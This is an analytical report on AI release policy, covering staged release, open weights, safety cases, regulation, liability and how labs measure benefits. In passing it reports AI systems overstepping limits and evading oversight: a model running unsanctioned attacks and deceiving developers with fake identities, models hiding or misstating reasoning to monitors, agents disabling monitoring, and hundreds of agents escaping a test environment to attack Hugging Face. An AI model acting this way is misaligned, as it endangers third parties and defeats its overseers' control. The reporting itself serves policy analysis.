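In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI had said that malicious use of the August version could change its plans, so the search for misuse could have affected the decision. It also had other reasons to publish. In August, it had said that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model would not have kept the technology from a determined attacker for long.

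### What the lack of evidence could show

Finding no evidence of misuse should reassure a lab more if the lab was likely to detect misuse that occurred. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 20% chance of serious misuse. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 2% if its monitoring caught such misuse nine times out of ten, but only to about 18% if its monitoring caught it one time in ten.

OpenAI's monitoring was probably more likely to detect misuse by amateurs, who discuss their plans in public, than by states, which don't. The evidence was therefore weakest for states, which are best able to run a disinformation campaign. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings did not rule out misuse by actors who are hard to observe.

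OpenAI also could not reliably recognise GPT-2's text when it appeared online. Its detector identified about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a thousand came from GPT-2. Of a million posts, the detector would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. OpenAI had said in August that a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

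The monitoring also covered only the versions that OpenAI had already published. To apply the results to the full model, OpenAI had to assume that people would use it much as they had used the earlier versions. That assumption was reasonable because the credibility scores were similar, but it would have been risky if the full model had been much more capable.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Mowshowitz quotes an earlier wording, "disproportionate", in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that the feared harms never materialised, probably in part because alternatives were already available. That may well be right, and the danger does look small in hindsight. But OpenAI did not know the outcome in February 2019, and it had little chance of seeing some of the harms it feared.

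Nobody measured the benefits lost during the nine-month delay either. Programmers were already using GPT-2 to complete code, and Grammarly was using it to correct grammar, but we don't know how much better the full model would have served them. The loss was probably modest, since smaller versions were available throughout. The GPT-2 release is equally weak evidence that staged release prevents harm and that it wastes much benefit.

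Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model between stages. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The gap between internal and public models

When a lab delays public release, its own staff usually keep using the model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around late June 2026, argues that such a delay can make the world less safe. The author's main worry is a takeover, in which an AI system or a small group using one gains control over everyone else.

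In this argument, a lab uses a strong model internally to do AI research. The model helps build a stronger one, and its aims may shape its successor's. The lab may already have made the decisive mistake internally by the time it considers releasing a model capable of a takeover. A test before public release would then come too late to prevent the mistake, particularly if the model can behave well during the test.

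A delay leaves the public with older models. Voters and officials underestimate what AI can do, outside researchers study outdated systems, and a few companies keep the most powerful tools to themselves. The author therefore opposes delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026 and had not released to the public four months later.

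The pace of development affects the gap between a lab's internal and public models as much as the delay does. If a lab's models double in ability every four months and the public gets them eight months late, the internal models are four times as capable as the public ones. Cutting the delay to four months would make them twice as capable, as would keeping the eight-month delay and slowing development so that ability doubles every eight months.

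A lab can also slow development, as OpenAI has since done. eWeek reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In another 2026 statement, OpenAI quoted its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and said it would work on international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

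The post accepts several objections, including that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term by keeping the model from criminals, and that public release helps rivals build powerful models sooner. It describes the help to rivals as plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but its guess is that the benefits are larger.

That guess needs more support than the post gives it. The argument depends on the public noticing what a new model can do and on governments responding usefully, and neither is certain. The author also thinks programmes like Project Glasswing miss most of the benefits of public release, but Glasswing probably preserved a large share of the benefit to defenders. One reader of the post concluded from the same premises that labs should instead delay development and internal use. This would address the danger at its source, whereas faster public release mainly helps outsiders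 anticipate it.

### Open weights despite expected deaths

A lab that considers the benefits lost to delay may find reasons to publish even a model that it expects to cause deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post from mid-2025, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author estimates that publishing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had these abilities. The author still thinks the benefits would probably outweigh the harm.

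Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. The author puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of much deadlier pandemics. The estimate is rough, as the author says, and depends heavily on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack.

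At $1–10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. The case for release depends instead on reducing the risk that humans lose control of much stronger AI later. Researchers outside the labs can retrain an open model and examine its internal workings, and open models show the public what AI can do.

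The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open weights would need to reduce expected deaths by only one part in 16,000.

The benefit needed is so small that almost any helpful effect would justify release. But a harmful effect of the same size would double the expected harm, and nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,000 in the risk of a future catastrophe. The conclusion depends on whether open weights make loss of control slightly more or less likely. The author thinks they make it less likely, but acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful systems.

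One reader of the post questioned the benefits, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of the largest open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit at much lower risk by publishing only small models. The author replied that researchers did use mid-sized models and would probably use larger ones in future. Another reader pointed out that a country such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model itself, could adapt an open one for weapons.

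A moral objection would remain even with better estimates. People killed in an attack would not have agreed to the exchange, and might have disagreed with the author's forecast of a takeover. The author partly accepts this, declining to campaign for such a release and calling it "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision.

The author would oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Until then, the post recommends removing dangerous virology from the training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and screening orders for synthetic DNA much more strictly. The author adds that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if labs gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

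## Requiring proof of safety to an outside party

The argument for publishing dangerous open weights came with the condition that an impartial third party should make the decision. Some people would apply that condition to every powerful model. They think a developer should have to show an outside judge that its model is safe enough, and that gaps in the evidence about harm should count against release.

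A release might have 100 units of benefit, 12 units of recorded harm, and between 0 and 200 units of unrecorded harm. A developer that relies on its records treats the unrecorded harm as zero and goes ahead. A judge who puts the burden of proof on the developer assumes the worst plausible figure, 200, and refuses approval. If the developer pays for a study showing that the unrecorded harm is at most 60, total harm is at most 72 and the judge approves. This gives the developer a reason to measure harm, because the judge assumes the worst plausible figure for any harm left unmeasured.

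### Why an honest lab looks harder for benefits

A lab collects much of the gain from a release, while strangers bear much of the harm. Even if everyone at the lab is honest, this affects which studies it pays for. Suppose a study costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a preventable harm of $100 million. On average it would prevent $10 million of harm, so it is worth doing. But if the lab would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and bad publicity, the study is worth $500,000 to the lab, which will probably not commission it. If the same $2 million instead bought a 10% chance of finding a $100 million benefit to customers, and the lab could collect 30% of that benefit in sales, the study would be a good investment because it would bring in $3 million on average.

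Honest staff may also check bad results more carefully than good ones. A safety test might wrongly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time. If staff accept every pass but repeat each failed test once, in case a bug caused the failure, that chance rises to 19%.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson expects companies that are further behind to be even more tempted to ignore safety concerns. OpenAI accepted the risk of losing customers this time, but Jackson argues that the public has no protection if the next company does not.

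Jackson also cites a test result that supports outside review more directly. On September 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some cases it created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI's own test had found that the model never went beyond its authorised target. The two tests differed, and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the institute published its finding 25 days after OpenAI released the model, too late to affect the launch.

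Some of the best-informed doubts come from inside the labs. For the Axios report on unreleased models, Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources also said some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company.

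The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many staff agree with them. They worry about losing control of models, so their concern has little bearing on diffuse harm. Still, they have seen evidence that system cards don't include, and an outside judge would need access to it.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have long debated the precautionary principle, which concerns how to act when evidence of harm is missing. In its weak form, the principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. OpenAI follows similar reasoning when it adds safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Few people object to the weak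 form, but it doesn't determine when a developer should withhold a model.

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its proponents have proved it safe. Applying it to AI releases would set a very demanding standard. To show with 95% confidence that a harm affects fewer than one user in 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 users and find no cases. They would also have to be able to recognise any case that occurred. If the harm has other common causes, as loneliness and poor judgement do, they would need a much larger study that compared users with similar people who had not used the model.

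In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids precautions as well as risky actions. For example, a developer can't prove that releasing a medical model is safe, and a regulator can't prove that patients will be safe without it, so the principle rules out both releasing and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some risks and tend to notice the ones that are easy to picture.

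Defenders of the requirement reply that a developer can release a withheld model next year but can't recall published weights, so keeping the choice open can be very valuable. Suppose a model brings 12 units of benefit a year for ten years, and is equally likely to do no harm or 20 units of harm a year. Publishing its weights now has an expected net benefit of 20 units over the ten years. If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is harmful, waiting a year and publishing only if it is harmless has an expected net benefit of 54 units, even though it gives up the first year's benefit.

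| Choice | Average result if a year's study reveals the harm | Average result if it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +20 | +20 |
| Wait a year, then publish unless the model proves harmful | +54 | +18 |
| Offer the model on the developer's own servers, and withdraw it after a year if it proves harmful | +56 | +20 |

Irreversibility is a strong argument against publishing a model's weights immediately, but not against a release that the developer can stop. Even for open weights, the argument for waiting a year depends on learning something in that time. If the harm is too slow or too scattered for a study to detect, waiting only loses a year's benefit.

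Sunstein points out that delay can be irreversible too, since patients who die waiting for a treatment can't benefit from it later. But in later work he accepted a narrower principle, under which society should accept some loss to keep its options open when a harm would be irreversible or catastrophic. Supporters of the strong form can add that each month of delay does limited harm, whereas the worst outcomes have no such limit. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence of safety for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but it hardly applies to one that might make its users slightly more gullible.

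### Safety cases

In a practical version of the strong form, the developer provides a convincing argument, called a safety case, instead of proof. The argument starts with a precise claim about a particular setting and period, for example that the model, running on the developer's servers with its current filters, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack in the next year. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests and that thieves could not obtain the weights, until test results or other evidence can support each claim directly. The judge can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

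Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers want safety cases to show that the chance of catastrophe stays below an agreed level for as long as a model is in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents, whereas AI companies set their own limits.

The method works less well as the number of dangers grows. If a case depends on several independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 95% for five claims and 61% for fifty. The method also works less well for vague dangers. A developer can test whether a filter blocks questions about a virus, but it can't easily break down the claim that a chatbot doesn't weaken its users' judgement into smaller ones, because nobody has agreed what such weakening would look like or how much of it is normal.

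A safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed the method for mature technical systems, and that it could create a false sense of safety when applied to frontier AI. Before July 2026, a case for testing OpenAI's models in an isolated environment might well have looked sound, but then hundreds of agents got out of that environment and attacked Hugging Face together.

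### Who checks now

The United States has several partial checks on frontier models, and Amodei (2026) has proposed a stronger one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. All of them focus on catastrophes and security.

| Check | Who judges | Power to stop a release | Diffuse harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | The federal government | Informal, one customer at a time | Not covered |
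| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor hired by the company, and its board | None | Not named |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, who receive reports | None | Not covered |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Government agencies or testers they license | Yes | Not named |

In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices and was meant to keep a capable model away from attackers.

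The request followed a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI 17 months earlier. Customer-by-customer approval gives an outside party real control, but because the request is informal, OpenAI has no published standard to meet and the public cannot check the decision.

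The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is broader but weaker. It creates no legal duties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems without permission. It also covers alignment in general, so a company could monitor sycophancy under it but doesn't have to.

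The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The companies may therefore hire auditors up to a month before setting the standards those auditors are supposed to check, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors will judge whether a company's controls work, not whether it should release a given model.

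The value of an outside audit depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Such arrangements also favour quick, numerical tests over slower studies of how people are affected, so they are especially likely to miss diffuse harm. Proposed remedies include paying auditors from a common fund, having a regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish.

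California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's definition of a catastrophe closely resembles OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and also refers to a single incident, so developers don't have to report slow or scattered harms.

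Within months, SB 53 proved too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face, an omission that Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A duty to publish also depends on enforcement. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog group's complaint that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control.

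Amodei's November proposals come closest to requiring proof of safety to an outside party. Under the proposals, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access", which could let them see the kind of evidence that worried staff describe. Amodei also wants limits on how fast AI improves, including a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.

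These proposals still put the burden on the government to find an unacceptable risk, so a gap in the evidence would not automatically stop a release. They also leave most diffuse harm to others. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's earlier policy framework, would let states regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. A state could pass a strict law on companion chatbots, for example, but nobody would have to show before release that a chatbot was good for its users.

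### Making labs pay for harm

Legal liability could make a lab count harm to others without requiring an outside party to approve its releases. If a release earns a lab $50 million and costs strangers $80 million, a lab that must compensate them in full will not go ahead. No official has to estimate the harm in advance, because the lab has a reason to do so. But the lab pays only for harm that victims can prove. If they recover less than $50 million, or 62.5% of their losses, the release is still profitable.

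Victims of diffuse harm may recover nothing, because a civil court normally requires them to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose 100,000 people in a country fall victim to a type of fraud each year, and a new model raises the number to 140,000. The chance that the model caused any one victim's loss is then 40,000 out of 140,000, or 29%. Unless victims have better evidence about their own cases, they all lose, and the lab pays nothing for the 40,000 additional frauds.

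Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that plaintiffs must prove which defendant harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES in pregnancy recover damages from manufacturers according to market share, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills. This approach works for a standard product with a known effect, but AI models differ from one another, and for many diffuse harms researchers haven't yet shown that any model was a cause. Liability is also weaker for catastrophic harms, since no company could pay for a pandemic that cost the world trillions of dollars.

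California is testing another legal route. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It says hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has obstructed the state's investigation.

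In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

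The suit relies partly on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against a danger to the community without proving each person's loss. In principle, that law fits cases where many people are each harmed slightly. But this case is about break-ins with known targets, and about OpenAI's testing rather than a release. To sue over a gradual decline in people's judgement, a state would still have to show that a company's models had caused it.

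Lawsuits may also discourage labs from looking for harm. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lab that had studied these problems less would have given the state less evidence. Courts can limit this effect by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself, but they would need to know which tests a careful lab should have run.

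### The case against outside approval

An outside judge may end up serving the companies it is supposed to check, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials need the labs' technical knowledge and access to their models, and some will hope to work for the labs later. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a few well-funded organisations can evaluate frontier models rigorously, so there is little competition among evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal to require evaluators without financial ties to the company and a system that rates and assigns them, so that a company can't choose the most lenient one.

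Requiring approval can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. A $20 million approval process costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $50 million. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it calls for rules, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the latest proposals got a chilly reception outside the company. Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to examine the details, such as whether small developers are exempt.

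The slowness of outside review may be harder to fix. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month review of the earlier model would still have been under way when its successor was ready. Delay can also keep a worse model in use. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests were right, delaying GPT-6 Astra would have left customers with the more dangerous model. Evaluators who worked inside a lab during training could finish sooner, but they would find it harder to stay independent of the lab's staff.

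Officials who approve models, like drug regulators, could expect more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless delay, so they would tend to hold up any model that might cause a visible disaster. They would have much less to fear from a chatbot that made millions of people's decisions slightly worse, because nobody could trace those decisions to the approval. Outside approval could replace the lab's bias towards release with a bias towards delay, and still leave diffuse harm out of the decision unless the law required officials to look for it.

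## How well labs measure benefits

The worked example in the first section assumed that a developer's records capture 80% of a release's benefit. That assumption may not hold. Labs have a lot of data about their customers, but most of it measures how much people use a model and whether they like it, rather than how much good the model does.

Use, satisfaction, output and welfare are easy to confuse. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write an essay. The messages the lab records are use, a thumbs-up, if the student gives one, is satisfaction, and the essay is output. Welfare is how much better off the student and everyone else are as a result, which could be negative if the student needed the practice. A lab's servers log use automatically, and a rating button is easy to add. Measuring output means counting finished work, often outside the lab's product, while measuring welfare means comparing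 people's lives with and without the model.

### What the labs' usage studies show

OpenAI has published the largest study of chatbot use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, followed the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They used automated classifiers to sort a representative sample of conversations, so no researcher had to read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and wanted a task done in 40%. The other 11% were mostly personal reflection and play. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

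The study covers only consumer accounts. United Nations University notes that it leaves out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, so it provides little evidence about companies or children.

The researchers also tried to measure satisfaction, using a classifier that rated the quality of each interaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the study's methods, points out that human raters barely agreed on this measure. On 149 test conversations, their agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't tell from a transcript whether a conversation went well, a classifier's rating means little. Direct feedback from users is stronger evidence. According to a passage quoted in National Review, requests for advice did better than other requests on both user feedback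 and the classifier's ratings. But users sometimes give high ratings to answers that harm them.

OpenAI describes the findings as showing "real economic value". In a passage quoted by the news site DESIblitz, the researchers are more careful, writing that the faster growth of non-work use suggests the gains in welfare could be substantial. A count of messages doesn't measure how much better off people are. The researchers' guess is still sensible, because people rarely keep going back to something useless, but people also go back to things that can leave them worse off, such as slot machines.

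Anthropic's equivalent is its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. It found an "artifact" in 93% of conversations in its chat and office-work products, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). This comes closer to measuring output, but it shows only that Claude wrote something, which the user may have discarded. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) nevertheless described the 93% as conversations "producing useful outcomes".

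Anthropic also reports that conversations that produce more valuable work use more computing power. It estimates value from the wages of people who do such tasks. Marketing managers, for example, earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' work use about 2.5 times as much text as those about editors' work. Wages measure what the work would cost if a person did it, but not whether Claude did it well. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) did try to measure success by having Claude answer questions about transcripts of its own conversations.

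The June edition includes a survey of about 9,700 users, of whom 86% reported that AI made them faster at work, 82% that it widened the scope of what they did, and 69% that it improved quality. Anthropic says the sample does not represent the public. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, which matters more here because people who tried Claude and found it useless had mostly stopped using it. If 1,000 people try a tool and it helps 400 of them, all 400 might stay, along with 60 of the others out of habit. A survey of the remaining users would then find that the tool helps 87% of them, although it helped only 40% of those who tried it.

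Neither company's study can show what people would have done without the model. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) notes that the labs' data contain little about what people do outside the chatbot. A user who gets a recipe from ChatGPT might have found it in a cookbook a minute later, but the transcript wouldn't show that. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data and that the analyses they publish often answer the labs' own questions. Anthropic has let three outside groups design studies of Claude's usage data, but it ran the data collection for them.

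### Programmers who felt faster

Programming is a good field for comparing the measures, because programmers use AI heavily and outsiders can count much of what they produce. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had sped them up, so a survey would have recorded a benefit.

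METR (2025) cautioned against taking the slowdown it measured to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between the time people thought they saved and the measured effect is more lasting, since better tools don't make people better at guessing how long a task would have taken without them.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without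 AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

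METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part, and those who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raises this to about 20%, under assumptions chosen to produce a high estimate. Bowley warns against quoting the 18% figure as a finding.

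Selection skewed Anthropic's survey toward overstating the benefits, because it missed people who had given up on the tool. METR's trial was skewed the other way, since people who were unwilling to work without AI didn't take part. The bias in METR's trial gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them for comparison.

### More code, but few more finished products

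Even an accurate measure of speed doesn't show how much useful work results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared what each did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

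| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all the tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A lab would announce a gain of 180% if it reported commits, but only 30% if it reported releases. Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight, output at a given stage is Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is the work arriving from AI and H is human effort. Increasing X by 180% (multiplying it by 2.8) while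 H stays the same raises Y by only 24%, and even unlimited X would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new apps broadly rose from mid-2025 across the Apple, Google Play, Chrome and SourceForge stores, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them; the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable without being downloaded.

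*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records for 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. In their main estimate, AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, and two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains.

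A public target gives people a reason to game it, for instance by splitting one change into three. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The reversal result is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence about slow damage, because reversals don't count hidden defects or code that becomes hard to maintain. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The researchers write that their tests "do not show the value of the added code".

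### Gross gains and showcase examples

As output grew at the company in that study, monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The cost per pull request went up more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still small compared with an engineer's wage. The demand on reviewers' attention was probably a bigger burden, since each reviewer's load doubled.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted the tools, although sales also depend on how many customers want Claude. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An employee whose agents do 25 hours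 of work a week, and who spends 15 hours checking it, gains 10 hours. A usage log would show the 25 hours of agent work but not the time spent checking it. An employee who skips the checking appears to gain all 25 hours until someone finds a mistake.

Some gains to one person are losses to another. If a hundred applicants for one job use a chatbot to polish their letters, each may report a benefit, and a lab that adds up satisfied users would count all hundred, even though the employer still hires only one person.

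Showcase examples distort the picture in a different way, by leaving out ordinary cases. If one business customer in 10,000 has a spectacular success, a lab with 100,000 such customers will have about ten successes to put on its launch page. The choice of test matters too. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the AI system's lead over physicians was larger on very hard journal cases than on more typical emergencies, so the journal cases make for more impressive publicity. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a milder form of this problem, since their lists of benefits consist largely of favourable examples and usage counts.

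### Value that sales figures miss

So far the records mostly overstate the benefit, but sales figures can badly understate it, because many people pay nothing for a chatbot they value. Consumer surplus is the economists' term for the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States. In March 2026, they asked 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each offer to estimate that users would require an average of $124.50 a month. Multiplying this by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year. For comparison,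 they cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for the leading companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025.

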